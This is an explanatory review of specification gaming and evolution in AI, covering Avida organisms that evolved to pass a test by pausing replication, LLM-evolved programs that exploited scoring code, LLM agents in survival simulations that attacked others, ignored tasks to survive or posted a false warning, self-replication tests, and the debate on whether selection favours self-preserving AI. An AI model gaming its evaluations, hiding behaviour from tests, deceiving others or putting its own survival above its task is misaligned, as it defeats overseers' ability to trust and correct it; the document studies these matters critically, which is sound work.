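Charles Ofria, one of Avida's developers, wanted to study how digital organisms become robust to harmful mutations. Faster replication would have confounded the results, so he tried to prevent the organisms from evolving it.

1. The system paused whenever a mutation occurred.
2. It ran the mutant in an isolated test environment and measured how fast it replicated.
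3. It deleted the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent, and otherwise left it in the population.

Replication rates stayed constant at first, then began to rise. Ofria eventually noticed that the test environment always supplied the same input numbers. Organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those numbers, so they passed the test. In the main population, they received other numbers and replicated faster than their ancestors. In an earlier account, Ofria told Discover (2005) that the organisms stopped processing numbers when tested, which would also have let them pass.

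Ofria then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as the inputs in the main population. This helped, but replication rates kept rising. The organisms still performed the logic functions that sped up replication, but only some of the time. An organism that performed a function half of the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and could benefit from the function afterward.

A calculation shows why this can work. Suppose a function makes an organism replicate four times as fast, and the system tests every offspring and deletes those that perform the function during the test. If organisms perform it with probability p, a share 1 − p of their offspring pass, and those that pass replicate at an average speed of 1 + 3p. The lineage's success relative to one that never performs the function is therefore (1 − p)(1 + 3p).

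| Probability of performing the function | Offspring that pass | Average speed | Relative success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 1/3 | 67% | 2 | 1.33 |
| 1/2 | 50% | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 3/4 | 25% | 3.25 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 0% | 4 | 0 |

Performing the function about a third of the time works best here. Ofria tested only mutated offspring, so this strategy harmed the real organisms less than the table suggests.

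Ofria's final fix worked. The system tracked replication rates along each lineage and deleted, in real time, any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors. Replicating slowly in a separate test no longer helped, because the system now measured organisms in their normal environment.

Both accounts come from Ofria, and neither gives the organisms' code or the number of runs. They are good evidence that organisms escaped the test, but they can't show how easily this evolves.

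### Why none of this requires an intention to deceive

The organisms that Ofria described as deciding to "play dead" arose through simple selection. Some mutants replicated faster whatever numbers they received, and the system deleted them. Others replicated faster except when they received the test's numbers, and the system kept them. Over many repetitions, the second type became common. Such an organism needs code that responds differently to certain inputs, but it needs no representation of Ofria or of the test's purpose. The Z80 programs that stopped early only during their arithmetic test worked in much the same way, by checking whether a register was zero.

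The falling creatures and the empty list have the same explanation. Selection depends only on the test result, so candidates with the same result do equally well, whatever the experimenter intended. Lehman and colleagues add that exploiting a loophole is often simpler than performing the real task. Walking requires coordinated limbs, while falling over requires only a tall body, so mutation will probably produce a falling creature first.

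People exploit badly chosen measures too. Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, mentions a French colonial programme in Hanoi that tried to exterminate rats by paying for their tails, which led people to farm rats. Unlike Krcah's poles, the farmers exploited the measure knowingly, but both the payment and the score rewarded something that could be achieved without serving the intended goal. An exploited measure is therefore poor evidence of intent. When a language model writes the mutations, it might exploit a loophole knowingly, but the resulting score can't show whether it did.

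### Raising a score and preserving a lineage

Falling over was useful to Sims's creatures only because it raised their score. Such strategies can even involve self-destruction. In the Atari game Q\*bert, an evolved player repeatedly lured an enemy into jumping off the platform with it. The player earned points for killing the enemy, and because of a bug, the game did not count the player's own death as a lost life. The program that deleted GenProg's answer files raised its score but gave its lineage no particular advantage, because its rivals got perfect scores too.

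Avida organisms that failed Ofria's test were deleted, so those that replicated faster could leave descendants only if they passed. The strategy that let some organisms escape the test therefore preserved their lineage.

A lineage can also gain an advantage without raising its score, even when selection depends on an explicit score. When researchers first evolved computer programs, the programs kept growing until the search became very slow. Most of the added code did nothing, but it protected offspring by making random changes less likely to hit working code.

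Suppose a program has 20 useful instructions and mutation changes one random instruction in each offspring. Every mutation then affects useful code. If the program also has 180 useless instructions, only 10% of mutations do. The longer program scores no higher, but many more of its offspring work as well as it does. This protection depends on how the system mutates programs. If every instruction has the same fixed chance of changing, adding useless code doesn't reduce the expected number of changes to useful code.

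Lehman and colleagues figuratively call this advantage evolution's own "agenda". It works against the experimenter because long programs take more computing time and improvements become rarer.

### Evolutionary computation and AI safety

In a 2019 paper, Lehman takes five problems that Amodei and colleagues had described for machine learning in general and applies them to evolution. His running example is an office-cleaning robot with an evolved controller.

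| Problem | How it could arise with the robot |
|---|---|
| Negative side effects | It breaks a vase on its way to a mess, because the score ignores vases |
| Reward hacking | It makes new messes, because the score counts each mess it cleans |
| Scalable oversight | It hides dirt under a rug, because thorough inspections cost too much and people only glance at the room |
| Safe exploration | It breaks vases while evolving, even though the score penalises this |
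| Distributional shift | It behaves badly in situations that it never met in training |

Lehman says that experimenters usually deal with reward hacking by changing the score and trying again when they see an unwanted result. In a simulation, a failed attempt wastes only time and effort, but a robot that evolves among people could do harm before anyone corrects the score. The other problems also don't show up in most simulated worlds, because these contain nothing valuable for a robot to damage.

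Lehman thinks evolutionary methods could also help make other AI systems safer, mainly because they are good at producing variety. Quality-diversity search could look for many different situations in which a system fails. In a single run, it has already produced varied images that an image-recognition network confidently misidentified. POET's obstacle courses could similarly test robot controllers. Such a search can find failures that people would not have thought of, but it can only find situations that its genomes can encode, and it can't show that no failures remain.

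Robustness to mutation could make exploration safer. A mutated copy of a safe robot controller may make the robot fall and damage itself. Lehman suggests finding controllers whose behaviour changes little when they mutate, so that the offspring of a safe parent are more likely to be safe. But if the parent has an unwanted behaviour, the same robustness would preserve it and make it harder for further evolution to remove.

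Lehman's most general suggestion is to involve people in selection, which could help with nearly all five problems. But people tire of judging candidates, so the method needs models that predict their choices. Lehman also leaves open whether safety methods designed for systems with an explicit objective would work for open-ended evolution, which has none.

### How often searches exploit their tests

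Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for surprising stories and chose 32 anecdotes from the 90 submissions. These numbers don't measure how often evolution defeats an experimenter's purpose, because nobody counted the experiments in which nothing surprising happened. Some of the anecdotes describe successes rather than failures. In one, researchers looked for ways a six-legged robot could walk without its feet touching the ground, which they thought impossible, and the robot turned over and walked on its elbows.

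The collection favours striking cases, but the ordinary scientific literature probably underreports reward hacking. Researchers tend to fix a faulty scoring function and publish only the final experiment, so Lehman thinks the field may underestimate how common the problem is.

Studies from 2026 have counted such strategies in searches where language models write the mutations. In *Evolution or Illusion*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran three of these systems on several standard tasks, 40 times each. One task was to schedule 300 database transactions, in three batches of 100, so that they finish quickly. The score was 10⁶/(1 + t), where t is the total running time. The best program that scheduled every transaction had a time of 227 and scored 4,386. Another program had a time of 46 and scored 21,277 by scheduling only one transaction from each batch. The scoring code checked that the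 transactions in the schedule were in a valid order, but not that every transaction was included.

In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) audited 600 runs on five tasks. For transaction scheduling and data-transfer planning, they reran promising programs and checked how much of the required work each one did. For a third task, scheduling requests to language models, the logs already contained this information.

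| Task | What the scoring code accepted | Runs whose best program did this |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction scheduling | Schedules with transactions missing | 3 of 120 |
| Planning data transfers | Plans that sent no data | 2 of 113 |
| Planning data transfers | Plans that misreported their price | 2 of 113 |
| Scheduling requests to language models | Serving only 2% of requests | 22 of 120 |
| Circle packing | None found | 0 of 120 |
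| Heilbronn triangle problem (placing points in a triangle) | None found | 0 of 120 |

The rates ranged from 0% to 18% across tasks. The scoring code for the last two tasks checks the output itself. The language model also affects the rate. The main runs used GPT-5 mini. When the researchers repeated transaction scheduling with Gemini 2.5 Flash, all 118 of the winning programs they checked scheduled every transaction.

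Even rare exploits can dominate the final result, because researchers usually keep the best program from several runs. AdaEvolve, one of the systems, found the program that scheduled only three transactions in 2 of its 40 transaction-scheduling runs. The chance of getting that program is 5% from one run picked at random, 15% from the best of 3 runs, and 44% from the best of 10. AdaEvolve's best program appeared to be 5.06 times as good as the best that the language model produced without evolution. After Oved and colleagues removed the exploits and gave both methods the same number of tokens, the ratio was 1.02.

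Exploits can also take over within a run. In the worst transaction-scheduling run, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used the same exploit.

Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, counted exploits among all the programs in a run, not just the winners. Their agents tried to pack 26 circles into a square to maximize the sum of the radii, for which the best known value is about 2.636. An AI reviewer flagged 7.8% of GPT-5.2-Codex's programs as exploits, and 16.6% when the agents could consult a database of earlier attempts. It flagged none of the programs by the smaller GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini. These figures come from two runs per setting and depend on the reviewer's judgement. However, runs without a reviewer support the difference between the models, since the larger model's programs reached impossible scores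 above 10¹⁰ while the smaller model's best score was a plausible 2.63598.

Ishibashi and colleagues tested two models, which is too few to establish their conclusion that more capable models exploit tests more often. Their results also don't show that removing exploits improved the search, since the larger model's best valid packing without a reviewer was at least as good as its best with one.

Oved and colleagues found no exploits in circle packing, although they looked only at winning programs. Agents' access to the evaluation code probably also contributed to the difference. In Ishibashi and colleagues' system, each agent could read files and run programs in a copy of a repository that included this code.

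Users of AlphaEvolve describe similar problems without giving rates. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), one user reports that the system created a new type of list and redefined its "length". Exploits remained common even though an AI critic looked for loopholes before each search. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) says that searches tend to stall or exploit loopholes unless the score rewards gradual progress. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) describes checking whether apparently perfect scores came from weak tests or faulty scoring.

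Researchers still mostly repair the test after finding an exploit, as Sims and Krcah did. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) evolved programs that decide which parts of a language model's working memory to discard. One mutation removed the code that limited how much a program could keep, so the program kept everything and got an artificially high score. Poudel and colleagues then made the evaluator check each program against the size rules before scoring its quality, and reject any that broke them.

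Limiting what mutations can change also helps. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025) reports that exploits were more frequent and harder to spot when the language model making the mutations could rewrite whole files than when it could make only limited edits. In one exploit the paper describes, a program that had to spread work evenly among a model's "experts", the parts that handle different inputs, scored well by giving 97% of them zero weight.

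## How language-model agents behave under survival conditions

The organisms in Tierra, Avida and similar worlds began as short hand-written programs or random neural networks, so most of their skill at surviving had to evolve. An agent built on a large language model starts with what the model learned in training, which included a great deal of human writing about hunger, danger and death. If the agent avoids dying in a simulation, it may have learned to do so from that training.

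### The Sugarscape experiment

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put language-model agents into a 30-by-30 grid world modelled on Sugarscape, a 1990s simulation of simple agents that compete for resources. An agent uses 2 units of energy to move, 1 to stay still and 150 to reproduce, and it gains 50 by stepping onto a food source. It dies when its energy runs out. It can also give energy to nearby agents, or kill them and take theirs. The instructions explain these rules but don't tell the agent to survive.

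The experiment used eight models: four from OpenAI, two from Anthropic and two from Google. The main test of reproduction used only GPT-4o-mini, because a growing population soon became too expensive to run. The agents in this test could not share or attack. They multiplied exponentially over 200 steps, and few died. Most reproduced soon after they had 150 units, while some saved up more first.

The timing of reproduction is poor evidence for the "intrinsic reproductive drives" that Masumori and Ikegami suggest the agents have. The prompt listed reproduction as one of six possible actions, and an agent that chose among them at random would also reproduce, on average, about six steps after it became able to.

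In larger groups capped at 60 agents, GPT-4o agents often shared energy and occasionally attacked. GPT-4.1-mini agents tried to reproduce often and shared little.

Two further tests put survival at risk. In the first, two agents started side by side with 20 units each and no food anywhere. In the second, an agent was instructed to fetch a treasure from the north within 20 steps. The route either was safe or led through poison, and the prompt included a warning that an agent that stepped on the poison would "die soon".

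Masumori and Ikegami don't state the number of trials, but all their percentages are multiples of one sixth and their reported spreads match six trials per condition, so the table gives counts out of six.

| Model | Attacked | Shared | Followed the task, safe route | Followed the task, poisoned route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
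| GPT-4.1-mini | 0 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3 | 0 | 6 | 5 |

Six trials give only rough estimates, and the 95% confidence interval for GPT-4o's attack rate runs from 36% to nearly 100%. The table doesn't support Masumori and Ikegami's conclusion that larger models are more aggressive, since GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked and the two Gemini models attacked equally often.

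An attack in this world could only postpone death. An agent that stayed still would last about 20 steps on its own energy, and about 40 if it killed its neighbour at once. The agents' observations couldn't establish this, because they covered only 5 by 5 cells and there might have been food beyond them.

Across all eight models, agents followed the instruction to fetch the treasure in 45 of 48 trials when the route was safe and in 31 of 48 when it was poisoned. Masumori and Ikegami conclude that self-preservation overrode the task. But an agent told that it will die soon may instead turn back because it expects to die before it reaches the treasure. Making the poison kill the agent only after it has collected the treasure, and stating this clearly in the prompt, would distinguish the two explanations.

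### Learned from text or evolved

The agents' behaviour in these tests did not evolve within the simulation. In the two-agent trials, the agents had 20 units of energy and needed 150 to reproduce, so they had no parents in the simulation and could not have offspring. GPT-4o's attacks appeared in the first generation, before selection could have had any effect.

Even in the longer runs with reproduction, there was almost no heritable variation for selection to act on. All agents in a run used the same model and rules, and Masumori and Ikegami describe no trait that could change as it passed from parent to offspring. The agents differed in their position, recent history and the randomness of the model's output. A long-lived agent's offspring might be born in a better place, but it would be no better at surviving than any other newborn.

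Masumori and Ikegami attribute this behavior to survival reasoning that models pick up from human text. People evolved to avoid death and have written about it at length, so a model trained to predict their writing could learn to make similar decisions. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it. All eight models learned from large amounts of human text, yet their attack rates ranged from zero to five in six. Later training, in which companies teach models to be helpful and avoid harm, probably accounts for some of the difference. Running the same trials on a model before and after that training would show how much.

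The prompt also supplied much of the survival theme. It told agents that they could "attack and kill" others, gave each agent's age as "steps survived", listed its parent and descendants, and asked for its "thoughts and feelings" before it acted. One agent wrote that it had to act "to preserve my existence" and then attacked. Unlike the evolved neural networks in the earlier simulations, a language model can state a reason for its actions. But it can write a convincing reason for almost any character, so the agent's sentence is weak evidence that it had a lasting goal.

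### How much the wording matters

Masumori and Ikegami repeated the two-agent test with one extra sentence: "You are a player in a simulation game." GPT-4o attacked in one of six trials, down from five, and Gemini 2.5 Flash attacked in none, down from three. Gemini 2.5 Pro still attacked in three. Some models also shared more, and GPT-4o-mini went from never sharing to sharing in three trials.

The researchers suggest that GPT-4o's attacks may reflect "genuine survival instincts", because they became rarer when an added sentence told the model it was in a game. But the result fits the opposite view at least as well, because the sentence didn't change the energy requirements or the consequences of running out, so a stable drive to survive should have produced similar behaviour. The evidence is thin either way, since a difference as large as GPT-4o's would occur about 8% of the time if the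 sentence had no effect.

Masumori and Ikegami report, without figures, that replacing "attack and kill" with milder phrases made little difference in preliminary trials. But agents given the coordinates of nearby objects gathered two to three times as much energy as agents given a map of their surroundings drawn in text characters.

Related studies have used other survival tasks. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) gave models from several families a voting task about survival, with 20 trials per prompt. It cautions that the results depend on the wordings chosen. It also states, as a premise rather than a finding, that language models "do not possess intrinsic survival drives".

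*Survival at Any Cost?* (2025) has a more thorough design than the Sugarscape trials. It ran each combination of model, experiment and resource level ten times. Agents started with 10, 15 or 30 units of power and had access to a shared battery. One condition changed only the prompt, adding moral and emotional instructions, so the effect of wording can be measured separately from the effect of scarcity.

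In *The Energy Society* (2026), an agent uses up part of its budget whenever it generates text and stops operating when the budget runs out, so long deliberation threatens its survival. Smaller models coped unexpectedly well with scarcity. Competing agents sometimes gave others self-serving recommendations. The study uses "survival" only as an analogy.

None of these studies repeats the Sugarscape experiment, so they neither confirm nor refute its attack rates.

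### Inherited personalities and lasting notes

In *TerraLingua* (2026), researchers at Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin describe a world in which agents inherit differences. Twenty agents start with 50 units of energy each on a 50-by-50 grid. They die when they run out of energy or reach the age of 100 steps. Food is scarce and concentrated in a few places. Agents can give each other energy, steal it, or use some of their own to produce offspring.

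They can also leave notes, which the researchers call artefacts. A note can outlast its writer, and other agents can read, edit, carry or destroy it. Every agent runs on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B.

The agents shared energy, announced their plans and divided up work. They wrote guides to finding food and rules for sharing it, and later agents extended these. Theft, deception and killing were rare, which the researchers attribute to the cooperative training of current models. However, one agent posted a false warning that food was scarce in the south, and noted that the warning was meant to keep others away. A separate language model identified these behaviours in the logs, so the counts depend on how that model classified them.

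The researchers ran each of eight versions of the world five times, for up to 3,000 steps or until the population died out. Six of them gave these averages:

| Version | Steps before the run ended | Notes per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Main version, with scarce food and minimal guidance | 1,671 | 5.3 |
| Instructions contain only the physical rules | 1,590 | 2.3 |
| Instructions encourage creativity | 108 | 9.6 |
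| Agents see the last 20 steps instead of one | 755 | 2.8 |
| The same, with plentiful food | 419 | 3.7 |
| Agents can't see existing notes | 2,251 | 3.3 |

When the instructions encouraged creativity, the agents wrote notes, neglected food and hardly ever reproduced. The average run ended only eight steps after the founders' maximum age. The change in instructions shortened the population's survival by a factor of 15, without any change in what agents inherited.

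Populations lasted longest on average when agents could not read notes. The researchers suggest this was because these agents had less to process. Notes helped communities coordinate, but on this evidence they did not help populations survive. Each average comes from only five runs, and survival times varied widely.

The two versions with a 20-step history differ only in their food supply. The one with more food ended sooner and had more fights over territory and more displays of dominance within groups. This is evidence against a simple rule that scarcity makes language-model agents aggressive, though the Sugarscape trials used other models and a much more extreme shortage.

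Agents in *TerraLingua* inherit seven personality traits, including openness, honesty and dominance, each written in the agent's prompt as a number between −1 and 1. When an agent reproduces, each trait has a 50% chance of changing by a random amount drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3. An offspring's trait typically differs from its parent's by about 0.2, while the same trait in two random founders differs by about 0.8. Offspring therefore resemble their parents, as evolution by natural selection requires.

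Because the model's weights never change, evolution can make the population more dominant or more open, but it can't improve the model's ability to plan or to understand a note. Notes also carry information between generations, and any agent that finds one can read it, so they spread knowledge through a community as well as from parent to child. In the main version, the longest chains of notes that built on earlier notes averaged about 175 links.

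Selection on personality is possible in this world, but a change in the average personality would not be enough to show it. The main version lasted at least 16 generations on average, and in that time random mutation alone would move a trait by about 0.85 if nothing limited it, almost half the width of the scale. Detecting selection would require a comparison run in which personality has no effect on who reproduces. At least one of the cultural results did not require inherited traits, since the notes were equally complex on average when agents had no personalities.

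### Which ingredients of evolution current agents have

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) compares language-model agents under three selection conditions. New agents inherit a mutated version of an existing agent's prompt. Selection favoured accuracy in one market, low use of tokens (the units of text that a model processes) in another, and neither in a neutral condition. Agents in the accuracy market became more accurate and used more tokens, while those in the token market used fewer and became less accurate.

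At the end of the neutral runs, the most successful founder's descendants made up 32% of the population on average, by luck alone. The figure was 47% in the accuracy market and 93% in the token market. In eight of the ten token runs, every remaining agent descended from a single founder, which never happened in the neutral runs. These results are good evidence that prompts can evolve by selection while the model stays the same. They don't show how much of the change came from new mutations, because a founder with an unusually suitable prompt could also take over.

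The market's software creates the new agents, but in *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026), a language model writes the program that produces its offspring, so copying errors can enter the genome as they do in Tierra. The researchers followed one lineage for three generations and sampled 20 offspring from each parent. Of the 60 offspring, 43 were exact copies and 17 had mutations, all of them lethal.

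The researchers then added comments to the program, which the model copies but which do nothing when the program runs. When a comment mutated, all 20 of the mutant's offspring inherited the change, as did all 20 offspring of one of them. Mutations can therefore be inherited in this system, but the only differences in survival were between working and broken copies.

These are controlled experiments with purpose-built systems. For general-purpose models, researchers have mainly asked whether a model can copy itself. In an earlier set of tests, RepliBench, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues found that five leading models did not pose a credible threat of self-replication but could do many of the component tasks. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole process in simplified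 tests at Anthropic, while small models still made mistakes when combining the steps. Anthropic's tests did not show a model spreading across real devices on its own, and according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026), critics argue that they did not show self-replication at all.

Self-replication would still not be enough for evolution, which also needs inherited differences between copies. Computers normally copy files exactly, so a model that copied only its weights would produce identical offspring. Some copies might last longer because they reached better hardware, but they would pass on the same weights as every other copy. Inherited differences would require changes to the weights, or to the instructions and stored memories copied with them.

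| System | Copying | Inherited variation | Differential persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sugarscape agents (Masumori and Ikegami) | The simulator creates offspring | None described | Yes, but unrelated to inherited traits |
| *TerraLingua* | The simulator creates offspring | Personality traits | Yes, but no demonstrated link to personality |
| *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* | The simulator creates agents with inherited prompts | Prompts | Yes, and stronger than in neutral runs |
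| *Self-Replicating Language Models* | The model writes its offspring's program | Small errors in the program | Only between working and broken copies |
| Anthropic's replication tests (Zhou and Freeman) | Yes, in simplified tests | None shown | None shown |

Commercial models can also count as a population if people do the copying. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) treats fine-tuning, retraining and distillation (training one model on another's output) as reproduction, and changes to the training data or architecture as mutation. Under its assumptions, families of models meet all three conditions for evolution. What persists then depends on which models companies choose to develop further.

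Agents that consist mostly of text could vary and spread more easily than whole models. The forum post *personality self replicators* discusses agents such as OpenClaw, which are defined by a few text files and use an external language model to think. Such an agent could reproduce by copying those files, without access to the model's weights, and its copies would inherit any edits. The post predicts that evolution could then quickly worsen the problem of self-replicating agents. In the market experiment, inherited prompts did respond to selection, which supports part of this prediction, but the agents did not have to find computing resources or keep themselves running.

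## Would selection make AI systems act for their own survival?

In a broad sense, families of commercial AI models already meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, with people doing the copying. Hendrycks (2023) argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that this selection will probably favour systems that preserve themselves at people's expense. Critics accept that AI systems evolve in this broad sense but think the outcome depends on who decides which systems get copied.

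### From competition to selfish traits

Hendrycks starts from the premises that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. Selfish behaviour here means behaviour that spreads a system's own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the system has any selfish intent. Hendrycks says that an AI that takes over a person's job is often behaving selfishly in this sense.

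The argument for the first premise has four steps.

1. Companies, armies and individuals adapt AI agents to different purposes, so the agents vary.
2. Developers modify earlier agents, train new ones to imitate them, or reuse their designs and training data. New agents therefore resemble old ones even when developers train them from scratch.
3. Users adopt some agents more than others, so some designs spread faster.
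4. Companies and countries that let AI make more decisions, with fewer checks, outcompete those that hold back. Oversight weakens, and people's intentions have less influence on which agents spread.

Selfish traits could then spread without anyone wanting them. Hendrycks compares an agent told never to break the law with one told only not to get caught. The second agent has more options, so it will generally achieve more for its owner. He also imagines two AIs, one easy to switch off and the other so built into daily operations that switching it off would seriously disrupt them. People are more likely to switch off the first, so the second persists.

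Hendrycks cites the Price equation as the formal basis for applying Darwin's theory outside biology. If copies inherit a trait unchanged, the equation is:

change in the trait's average = Cov(w, z) / w̄

Here z is a system's value for the trait, w is the number of copies it contributes to the next period (including itself, if it lasts), and w̄ is the average of w. Suppose half of all agents are hard to switch off (z = 1) and half are easy (z = 0). If the hard ones contribute 1.2 copies each and the easy ones 1.0, the covariance is 0.05 and the share of hard ones rises from 50% to 54.5%. If developers dislike the trait and the hard ones contribute only 0.5 copies each, the covariance is −0.125 and their share falls to 33%. Both cases are examples of selection, and Hendrycks and his critics mainly disagree about whether the covariance would be positive or negative.

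If some systems simply last longer than others and no later system copies them, Godfrey-Smith would call this culling. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* uses simulations to argue that populations can undergo Darwinian evolution even if their members never reproduce. On that view, persistence alone would count as Darwinian evolution, but Hendrycks's prediction that generations will become increasingly selfish still requires later systems to inherit selfishness.

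Hendrycks cites the history of AI as evidence that competition already erodes safety. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero taught itself by playing millions of games. Large language models then gained abilities their developers had not anticipated. This history is good evidence that developers will give up transparency for performance, but not that self-preserving systems outcompete others, because nobody adopted these systems for being hard to shut down.

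### Domestication and blind selection

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks switches between two meanings of natural selection. To show that AI systems are subject to natural selection, he uses the minimal definition, which covers any process that meets Lewontin's conditions. But his evidence that selection produces selfishness comes from wild organisms, where selection is blind. Dog breeding meets the same conditions, and it has made many breeds meek and obedient, because people killed aggressive dogs or stopped them from breeding.

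Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. If the population regains control, it "goes feral" and blind selection resumes. AI systems are domesticated by this test, since people decide which ones to develop, release and retire. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making altered copies of itself. A domesticated system can still be dangerous. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for lethality.

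The distinction is a matter of degree. Boudry and Friederich use Godfrey-Smith's idea of a "Darwinian space", in which evolving populations range from textbook cases to marginal ones along several dimensions, including how accurately individuals are copied, how smooth the fitness landscape is, and how much success depends on an individual's own features. AI development looks marginal on several of these. Engineers make large changes on purpose, and they borrow ideas from competitors, which mixes the lines of descent. Boudry and Friederich give the most weight to a further dimension, whether intelligent agents direct the process, especially the selection.

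Competition between companies might still produce results that no company wants. Boudry and Friederich respond that aviation and nuclear energy both became safer in competitive markets. Airlines compete partly on safety, and the security failures revealed by the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. They acknowledge that AI has many more uses than a reactor, which makes its failures harder to foresee, and that its developers understand its inner workings less well. Early plant breeders also worked without understanding heredity, and some of the potatoes they bred were poisonous.

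The airline example works best for harms that, like plane crashes, customers notice and can blame on a particular company. If an AI system pleases its users while harming others, or fails so rarely that nobody sees a pattern, customers have much less reason to switch to a safer one.

An AI that understood what its breeders wanted could also hide its motives. Boudry and Friederich reply that an AI can hide selfish motives only if it already has them, so this argument assumes the selfishness that selection is supposed to explain. Their reply holds for deliberate scheming, but concealment can evolve without prior motives, as it did in the Avida organisms that escaped Ofria's test. Those organisms gained by copying themselves faster outside the test. An AI system that cannot copy itself would need some other advantage, such as users who prefer systems with the hidden trait.

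### Breeder and ecosystem scenarios

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published *Evolvable AI* in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences. In the abstract, they define evolvable AI as systems whose "components, learning rules, and deployment conditions" can undergo Darwinian evolution. They distinguish a breeder scenario, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from an ecosystem scenario, in which selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes.

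According to the abstract, selfish replication in ecosystems "reliably" leads to cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation. Tierra, one of the paper's main examples, supports part of this claim, but its parasites could evolve only because Ray let organisms run each other's code.

Most current uses of evolution in AI fit the breeder scenario. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* lists several of the paper's examples, including Promptbreeder and EvoPrompt, which evolve prompts, and AutoML-Zero, which evolved short programs that rediscovered basic machine learning ideas. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think that newer systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine are moving closer to the ecosystem scenario.

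Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also expect AI to evolve much faster than organisms do, partly because it can pass on what it learns. Developers can put an AI system's improvements into an adapter, a small set of extra weights that attaches to other copies of a model, and can also merge the weights of several models. The researchers compare this to the way bacteria can acquire genes for antibiotic resistance from other lineages.

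Boudry and Friederich argue that the same borrowing between lineages makes AI development less Darwinian. Both descriptions can be correct, since borrowing makes family trees harder to draw but also lets a useful trait spread faster. Antibiotics, for example, still select for resistance genes that bacteria acquired from other bacteria. The speed of spread matters more for judging risk than how closely the process resembles textbook Darwinian evolution.

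Evolvable AI could also do harm without being more intelligent than people. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates mammals although it has no intelligence. Harm does not require manipulation either. Cyanobacteria made much of the planet hostile to earlier organisms by filling the atmosphere with oxygen, a by-product of photosynthesis. AI systems and people need some of the same resources, so an efficient self-replicator could cause harm by using up those resources. *Robot Evolution* similarly argues that physical robots with only the intelligence of an animal could cause serious harm.

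Müller, Steels and Szathmáry reject the comparison with domestication mainly because of the traits developers select for. A cow that gives more milk is no better at escaping from a farm. But AI developers select for cognitive ability, and a system that is better at planning and at predicting people is also better able to evade their control. They warn, in a passage Boudry quotes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, that selecting for cognitive ability closes "the very gap that enables human control".

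Boudry replies that chess programs have far surpassed the best human players without becoming harder to control. Chess programs are a weak test, because nothing they learn about chess would help them evade an operator. But Boudry is right to distinguish ability from inclination. Selecting for cognitive ability makes an AI system better at escaping if it tries to, but the argument about cows and milk does not show whether such selection also makes the system more likely to try.

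According to The Brighter Side of News, the paper acknowledges that no known agent can fully replicate itself, that people still maintain the machines AI runs on, and that self-improving systems remain in sandboxes. It also describes catastrophe as less likely in the breeder scenario.

### The exchange in PNAS

In July 2026 PNAS published *Domesticated, not feral*, a letter by Boudry that condenses the arguments of his essay. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered it in the same journal with *Reply to Boudry*, and Boudry then responded on his blog. Both sides think that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be dangerous. Boudry mainly objects that the paper overstates how close such evolution is.

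Researchers disagree about whether current methods still count as breeding. Boudry points out that people choose the coding benchmarks that largely determine which agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine reproduce. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry had argued in April that anyone can copy and modify models whose weights are public, so selection by many users, hobbyists and competitors "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". Boudry calls this breeding by many breeders, similar to the way many farmers produced medieval crop varieties without central coordination. Boudry argues that varied preferences make it less likely that all AI systems will evolve towards the same selfish type.

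People can select for traits without meaning to, even though, as Boudry says, selection by many people is not blind. Darwin called this "unconscious selection" when he wrote about breeders. If users keep the AI companion they feel most attached to, companions that make users reluctant to leave will spread, even if no user or developer set out to create them. Boudry compares AI designed to maximise engagement to cigarettes, whose harm comes from a company's pursuit of profit. The company would be responsible for the AI's harm too, but a trait that keeps users engaged would still help the system persist.

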